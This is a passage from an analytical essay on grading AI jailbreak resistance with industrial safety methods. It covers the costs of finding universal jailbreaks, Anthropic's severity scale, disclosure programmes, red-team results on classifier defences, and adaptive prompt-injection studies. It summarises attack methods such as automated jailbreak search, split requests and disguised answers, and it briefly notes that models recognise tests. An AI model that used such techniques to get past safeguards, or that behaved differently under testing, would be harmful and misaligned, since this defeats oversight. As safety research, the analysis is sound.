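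Writing such a level is much easier than showing that a model meets it, since no company can hire a hostile intelligence service as a tester. It may also be unclear why a level was chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored G42's framework and 11 others against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk, the starting point of a SIL calculation. The assessment came from SaferAI, which G42 credits with helping to write its framework.

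In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that measures attacker effort in dollars, ranking models by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they combined known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidates. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The test used 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber attacks.

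Testing ran in three stages to save money. A candidate jailbreak first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Candidates that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal for that model and domain. Automated judges decided whether each attempt had worked. Checked against human reviewers, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, so the true counts are probably higher.

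| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of each, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These averages are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and may want to be sure that it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding and confirming the first one:

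cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker screens each candidate on eight of 103 requests and tests the one in ten that survive on the other 95. That takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 875 attempts and $87.50 for 50 candidates. If the jailbreaks in the pool are mostly variants of one idea, the attacker has fewer separate chances of finding a universal one, and correcting for this raises the cost. On this measure, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in four of the domains, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The headline that both broke for under $300 is therefore true of the averages but not of this estimate for Gemini. Random search broke none of the four models in biology.

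For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,000. This figure is the zero-failure calculation converted into dollars. It is the same wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the limits of the test and cannot show which of the two models is stronger. Timm and colleagues also excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to a model's answers, although these can work well against the most robust models. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute has broken every model it tested, and measures the effort in expert time, which was five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

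FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under Version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the types in the test reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but that one failing it is certainly below the state of the art, because other developers already use defences that would have stopped the attacks. They plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

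This is a demand for zero, but only for a specified set of low-effort attacks, so it can be met and tested. It probably corresponds to around SL 2 in IEC 62443, since the random search needs little money or skill once somebody has built the software. However, the bar depends on what other developers have achieved, not on how much harm an authority will tolerate, so a model with poor safeguards could pass if every other developer's safeguards were also poor.

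### The first attacker pays

The main weakness of grading by effort is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. If somebody spends $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the cost averages about $14 per person, and the copiers pay almost nothing. In the Common Criteria example, the expert's jailbreak scored 10 points, but a layman who pastes it in the same afternoon scores zero, so the chatbot loses its rating even though it hasn't changed.

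Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some vulnerabilities allow many breaches to follow the first with little effort. They defined their effort measure, E, only for the first breach through a given vulnerability, so it leaves out repeat breaches, which could cause most of the harm with a public chatbot. Smart card evaluators partly address this by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card, then adding the two scores. For jailbreaks, it would be better to keep the scores separate, because the difficulty of finding a jailbreak offers no protection once repeating it takes no effort.

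Grading by attacker type is no more stable than grading by score. SL 4 is based on the assumption that an intelligence service's skills stay inside it. If the service's jailbreak leaks, a lone hacker can use it without a state's resources. But a group planning a serious attack has good reason to keep its jailbreak secret so that the developer doesn't block it. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a fair measure of protection against such a group, provided nobody else has already posted one.

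Attackers can also switch to another model. A group that can't get help from Claude Fable 5 could spend about $100 on Grok 4.5 instead, which is why FAR.AI's announcement says that safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards within reach. This is true only if that model is capable enough to help, and the leaderboard did not assess whether the answers obtained were accurate.

Automated search also reduces the first attacker's effort. FAR.AI's costs cover only the use of the models, not the work of building the software. Somebody has to do that work only once, and anyone with a copy could then run the software without being an expert. Skill still makes a large difference, as 77% of the expert's candidates were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But a program could learn to favour the techniques that experts choose. A lower price for using a model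 would also make it cheaper to break, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

Attacker effort can be converted back into the kind of failure rate that functional safety engineers use. If finding a new universal jailbreak takes 500 expert hours on average and attackers together spend 60,000 hours a year looking, they will find about 120 a year. SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure a decade for a function in constant use. To meet that limit, the average effort would have to rise to 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work, if each discovery counts as a single failure however many people copy it. If software then did the equivalent of ten times as much searching, the required effort would rise to 3,000 years.

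## The view that each jailbreak should be graded by its consequences

An estimate of 120 new jailbreaks a year counts them all equally, even though one might help a novice tidy up clumsy malware and another might let a criminal gang find unknown flaws in hospital software. Software companies have long rated security flaws by severity so they can fix the worst first, and some AI developers now want to do the same with jailbreaks.

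In early July 2026, just after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks by their consequences but covers only help with cyber attacks. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company wanted to help developers and governments discuss how much risk a given bypass creates. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Anthropic's Glasswing security programme are also working on the scale.

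### Five bands and four axes

The bands run from CJS-0 (None, or Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. If the ratio were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

An evaluator scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools provide | The output is as good as a specialist's, or greatly speeds up specialists, and misuse would be severe |
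| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities, of which three are real, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs hacking expertise to pick out the three.

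A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. This rule matters because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who gets an answer to a harmless debugging request that the classifiers would normally block has bypassed a safeguard without gaining anything dangerous.

Otherwise the evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level may be higher but never lower. An evaluator might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick fix, or because it becomes worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak. Even a jailbreak that scores zero for breadth can justify a higher level if a single output reveals a new critical flaw in very widely used software. The rule stops a developer from lowering the provisional level of a jailbreak in its own product, although the developer can still score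 the axes leniently.

Adding the scores can put very different jailbreaks at the same level. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a secret technique that gives experts a lot of help with many attacks might score 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. A public trick that gives a little help with a few attacks might score 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8. Braband objected to the failed IEC 62443 formula because it did arithmetic on ratings that only rank things, and the same objection seems to apply here.

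Adding the scores is partly justified if the scale is logarithmic, and Anthropic calls it "logarithmic in spirit". If each point stood for, say, a threefold increase, adding points would multiply the underlying quantities. That is plausible for harm, since twice as much help for twice as many attackers is about four times as bad. It would also explain why zero gain needs a special rule, because worthless help is harmless however many people have it, and a sum of positive scores cannot show that. But a point would have to mean the same multiple on every axis, which the phrase "logarithmic in spirit" does not establish.

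### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log one specially written line of text.

In two of Anthropic's three imaginary cases, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. These cases get the more severe ratings. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every vulnerability scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing each time, and the third rating is lower because the tools available to everyone else have improved. The lower rating does not break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule limits the evaluator's discretion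 within one assessment and the three cases are separate assessments.

Measuring gain against existing tools makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much harm a jailbreak adds. However, it makes one developer's rating depend on other developers' products, whereas functional safety engineers don't relax one plant's target because a neighbouring plant is less safe. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of four leading models were cheap to break. If evaluators counted those models, once jailbroken, as existing tools, weak safeguards at two companies would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Each company could then truthfully say that fixing its own jailbreak would achieve little, and all of the jailbreaks could go unfixed.

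The rule also suits Anthropic, which argued in June that the bypass that led to the export controls gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. On that evidence, the bypass would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to have someone else apply the scale, but it doesn't make the principle wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, proposed a similar rating system. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment as criteria, which match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The headline omits discoverability, but headlines are short, so this is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it.

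The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of these were already involved in the CJS draft, so the Forum's proposal could extend the approach to Meta and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, was not on the list. Member firms also might not use the ratings.

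A common vocabulary is useful, but a regulator would want each level to trigger a response, such as a deadline for a fix or a duty to notify the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) recommends that reporting rules separate reportable incidents from less serious ones and from early warning signs, which it says companies should share voluntarily. A severity level could mark that boundary. For example, the law might require a report within a day for CJS-3 and above, and leave the rest to voluntary channels. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in keeping mandatory reports few, but it is probably right that very broad duties would discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

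### From a severity level to a target

A CJS level describes a flaw already found, whereas engineers set a SIL before the machine is switched on. A developer could rate every known jailbreak correctly and still not know whether a model was fit to release, because the ratings don't include a limit on how many jailbreaks of each level are tolerable.

Severity is relevant to setting such a limit, as it was for the blade machine. An authority could use the bands to allow a service, for instance, at most one Critical jailbreak a decade and one High jailbreak a year. Developers already make a similar but rougher judgment before release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), their frameworks call for additional safeguards when a model could otherwise enable serious harm.

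An authority should define the harm with only two axes of the CJS score, capability gain and breadth, which describe the harm that a jailbreak makes possible. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how likely or how soon an attack is. A target already limits likelihood, so using all four axes would count it twice. Suppose a jailbreak gives expert help with many kinds of attack but takes a specialist six months to find. Its low discoverability might bring its score down to Medium. A developer who planned for Medium harm would then have safeguards that were too weak once the jailbreak leaked.

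Once the model is in service, the full score could help a developer decide what to fix first, and the number of serious findings could show whether the developer had missed the target. Take a limit of one Critical jailbreak a decade, or 0.1 a year. If discoveries are independent of one another and the developer is exactly on target, the probabilities for the first year are

at least one: 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

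at least two: 1 − 1.1 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.005

One discovery would be a warning, and two would be strong evidence of a missed target, provided they were not variants of one idea. A year without discoveries would prove little, because even if the true rate were three times the limit, the chance of finding nothing would be e^(−0.3), or about 74%.

A reported jailbreak should count as a failure even if nobody used it to cause harm. When technicians find a stuck valve during an annual test, they record a dangerous failure even though no vessel has ruptured. A researcher who reports a jailbreak has likewise shown that the protection was not working. But technicians test valves on a schedule, whereas the number of jailbreaks found depends on how many people look. A fair target would therefore have to specify a minimum amount of searching.

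### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

The CJS scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the industry's common standard for nearly two decades. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Anthropic's four axes "a solid foundation" but warns that organisations misused CVSS by letting its scores determine what to fix.

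A CVSS base score reflects how bad a flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using these scores alone to judge risk was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. US federal agencies nevertheless worked for years to deadlines based on the scores. The government's cyber security agency, CISA, has since replaced those deadlines with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which takes more circumstances into account.

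Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of CVSS-based strategies. However, EPSS does not account for how important the affected machine is to its owner, and no single score is enough, according to the newsletter.

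The CJS scale avoids some of this trouble because it accounts for how easily attackers could obtain and use a jailbreak, and its baseline moves as other tools improve. These are still judgments about what attackers could do, not evidence of what they are doing. Developers who host their own models can add such evidence by searching their usage records for a reported technique. They can also install a fix once for every customer, so a poor ranking may do less damage than it would under CVSS, which thousands of organisations used to decide which of many patches to install first. Developers lose these advantages when people download and run the models themselves.

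Resilient Cyber's more serious criticism is that the scale has no axis for where the model is used. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. Resilient Cyber expects each organisation to be left to adjust jailbreak ratings for this itself, as with CVSS, and predicts that most won't. A SIL handles this better because it is set for a function in a particular installation. The CJS level could describe the jailbreak, and each service's operator would then compare it with that service's target.

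A rival scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, is also modelled on CVSS, but it gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on models from many companies. The CJS scale measures breadth by the number of tasks instead, so the two systems could rank the same pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body like OWASP to own the jailbreak scale too, arguing that companies lack credibility when they maintain the scale for their own products. Its author is a founding member of the OWASP project and admits to bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the project's founders, so they would keep some influence over the scale if it moved there, though less than they have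 now.

### Jailbreaks that never reach the scale

A severity scale can only rate jailbreaks that somebody reports, and researchers often have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If a target were based on jailbreaks found in service, a company that ignored such reports would appear to perform very well.

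Google replies that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool, and that users can report bad answers within the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreaking technique rather than a single bad response.

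OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a limited embargo instead of permanent silence. They also want researchers to be free to warn governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness.

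If developers extended the CJS scale to these weapons, such agreements would also affect the ratings. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a company could lower the jailbreak's provisional severity by silencing the person who found it. The lower score is accurate as long as nobody else finds the technique, but the company cannot know whether somebody already has, since a criminal who found it would also keep quiet.

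The developers then grade the reports themselves, often against rubrics that outsiders cannot see. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. Fear of lawsuits may be another reason, because a written record of a serious flaw could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale as a step towards common grading and would like similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overrides would appear in published statistics.

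Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 meets several of these demands. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than the severity of the risk, because the programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed.

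The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them against one rubric, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each fix took. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated software vulnerabilities in much the same way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process. Developers can still choose not to respond to these reports.

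## Whether measured resistance lasts when attackers adapt

Developers fix reported jailbreaks, and attackers then look for new ones. Supporters of a numerical target must believe that real attempts will still resemble the tested ones for long enough to make the number useful. Most people who would rather grade the developer's care or the attacker's effort doubt this.

### A clean test and one new technique

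Suppose a safeguard withstands 30,000 independent test attempts without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one attempt in 10,000. Then somebody publishes a technique that works 80% of the time. If a share s of all attempts now use it, and the old bound still holds for the rest, the failure rate could be as high as

0.8 × s + 0.0001 × (1 − s)

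If only 1% of attempts use the technique, this comes to about 0.0081, or 81 times the bound. If half do, it is 0.40.

The testers need not have made a mistake. The technique would have worked on the day of the test, but hardly anybody was using it. If one attempt in 100,000 used it, a sample of 30,000 would contain 0.24 successes on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.24), or about 79%. The bound was true at the time, since the technique added only 0.000008 to the failure rate. A test of the same kind would have needed about 375,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

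Attackers choose techniques that work, so their attempts move towards whatever inputs the safeguard fails on. A valve's failure rate can also change after a test, for instance if the plant switches to a more corrosive fluid. But nobody chooses the fluid because it destroys valves, and a stuck valve in one plant doesn't make over-pressures more common in others.

When few users are trying to cause failures, a test can match real use quite well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The company forecast, for example, about 8.6 breaches of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. That check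 did not cover changes over time in what people ask, which OpenAI lists as a source of error. Old conversations also won't contain attacks invented for the new model.

### Three tests of one defence

Anthropic tested a defence called Constitutional Classifiers against prepared attacks and against people who could adapt their attacks. The defence uses one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited topics.

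*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first describes an exercise in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 made a serious attempt. Participants had ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all ten. The researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

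One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault. Many of the better reports also exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that gained points because of their length. Attackers who can adapt will target the weakest part of a system, including parts that nobody thought to measure.

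Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with thousands of automatically generated jailbreak prompts, including some kinds they had kept out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The third test was public. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the same work, 339 people attacked a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Together they spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 got past the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but nobody got past all eight for the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

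Nobody could have predicted this from the 4.4%, because it came from prompts that did not change in response to the defence. But the public test was easier for attackers than real misuse would be in two ways. A grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. The classifiers also stayed unchanged all week, so the test measured how long they lasted without maintenance. Anthropic says that in service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update them when it found a weakness.

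### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the older design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two weaknesses. Some attacks split a request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, and then built systems on the same idea that need less compute.

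They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight prohibited questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
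| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Treating the last column as a PFD would be a serious mistake, because it gives rates of discovery, which leave out everyone who copies a discovered jailbreak. Read as a PFD, the older design's figure of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per query would fall in the SIL 4 band, even though testers found four universal jailbreaks in that design. The production version would be better than SIL 4.

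The figures are more useful for ranking the systems, though the production version's single vulnerability is weak evidence. If that version were no more robust than the older design, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between exercises. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

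Jailbreaks that disguise a request can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two such jailbreaks. This loss of accuracy gives some protection even after a jailbreak succeeds, but Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that reduced accuracy less. OpenAI found one in its own tests of GPT-5.6 the same year. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

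### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted biological misuse. Breaking through the first system's safeguards took an expert ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second system's took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

This is fairly good evidence of improvement, even though it rests on two searches. If every hour of work had the same chance of success and the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 comparisons. The constant chance of success is a crude assumption, particularly since the first expert could reuse somebody else's discovery.

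Under the same assumption, though, a single seven-hour search is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average effort anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. An assessor could reasonably rank the second system above the first but could not certify that breaking it takes seven hours.

A regulator also cannot assume that later models will be harder to break. The institute broke every system it tested, including some recent ones that it broke with basic, publicly available techniques. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably more robust either. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks differences in robustness come mostly from how much work developers put into their safeguards.

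In the institute's tests of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI described in July 2026, both sides adapted. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI had already spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak from that search, the model solved 10.0% of the hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%, though this result applies only to that jailbreak.

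The search behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but it used a fixed pool of known techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. The experts also had help that no real attacker gets, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the program that monitored the model. So an outsider would probably need longer than they did.

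Resistance has continued to improve on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, where OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also bases its claim of greater robustness on internal and external attempts to break the model. These attempts are better evidence than a fixed set of requests if the testers could adapt their attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive tests compared

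A direct comparison tests the same defences against fixed attacks, which are prepared beforehand, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads for someone else. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the attacker searches for a way past the defence in much the same way.

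*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Success rates reached 50% in the adaptive test, and several of the defences that did badly there had low rates in the fixed test.

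The error in fixed tests varies from one defence to another, so assessors cannot correct every result by the same factor, and a fixed test can also rank defences in the wrong order. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises that study's result as attack success rates above 90% against twelve published defences.

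Some defences survive attackers that adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the zero-failure formula, that supports a failure rate below 0.0002 against this attacker. Such a filter suits a known secret better than disguised weapons instructions, but the result suggests that adaptation is a much smaller problem where a program can check for exactly what it has to block.

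Adaptive testing is still far from routine. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) described it as limited in scope for agents that browse the web. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. They worry mainly that testers will miss dangerous abilities, but a model that refused more often when it recognised a test would also make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

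### Expiry and renewal

Developers can make a universal jailbreak harder to find, and adaptive testers can often tell which of two systems is harder to break. But those testers still keep succeeding eventually, so a failure rate per attempt can quickly become obsolete. A regulator who wanted a number would do better to use the hours of expert attack a system had withstood rather than the failure rate, and to set a date after which the system must be tested again.

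A certificate might have to expire very soon after it is issued. Suppose a new universal jailbreak for a model appears four times a year on average, at unpredictable moments. The chance that none has appeared after t years is e^(−4t), which falls to 90% after about ten days. A regulator who wanted to be 90% sure that a certificate was still true could let it run no longer than that, whereas an engineer may leave a valve for a year between tests.

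Regular retesting limits how long a safeguard stays broken, as it does for the valve. If the developer tests every week, and finds and fixes whatever is in circulation, the valve formula gives the share of time during which a jailbreak works:

4 × (1/52) / 2 ≈ 0.038

For a valve, this would also be the share of demands on which it fails. But a working jailbreak attracts people. If attempts arrive ten times as often while the jailbreak works, and all of those attempts succeed by using it, about 29% of all attempts will succeed. Daily tests would reduce this to about 5%.

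These figures assume that each test finds the new jailbreak. Running the same 30,000 prompts again would not find it, so the testers have to be free to invent attacks, and they have to start again after every update. Once people start using a technique that the testers missed, monitoring can reveal it. Monitoring works best against a popular jailbreak, which leaves many traces, and worst against a careful group that uses its own technique a few times.

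None of this works for models that people download. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot patch them, and that users can switch off separate safeguards such as monitoring. A regulator could let the certificate for such a model expire, but the copies would remain in use.

Renewal also depends on outside testers having access to each new model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the UK institute would not get new models from either company. By December the institute had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*), so its work on OpenAI's models had not stopped. But those results measured how well the models could hack, and they don't replace a new test of the models' safeguards.

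## Whether layers of safeguards add up

Any single protection in an industrial plant can fail, so engineers combine several to reach strict targets. Anthropic takes the same approach, called defence in depth, with Fable 5. It says that none of the model's safety mechanisms is perfect alone, but that together they make it "very difficult to misuse". The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how often they fail together.

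### When a layer earns credit

In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about 0.1 times a year. The control system should then shut off the steam (failure probability 0.1), an operator should respond to an alarm (0.1), and a relief valve should open (0.01). If all three fail, there is still only a 0.1 chance of a spark and a 0.1 chance that someone is nearby:

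0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ a year

If the trouble starts with a failure of the steam control itself, the control system cannot be counted as a layer, and the result is ten times higher. The alarm counts as a separate layer only because it is wired to a different controller.

Under the draft, a layer must reduce the risk at least tenfold, be designed for one particular hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, and allow regular testing. Rausand says that to establish independence, engineers must show that there is no potential for a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several layers at once.

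*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how Britain's safety regulator checks companies' claims about their layers of protection. A layer has to "detect – think – do", but companies often claim credit for an operator who would only notice the hazard. The regulator also refuses credit when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor, because one broken sensor would disable both layers. Before the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, tank filling relied on operators both to run the process and to catch mistakes. Afterwards, companies added an electromechanical final layer.

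### The arithmetic of a shared cause

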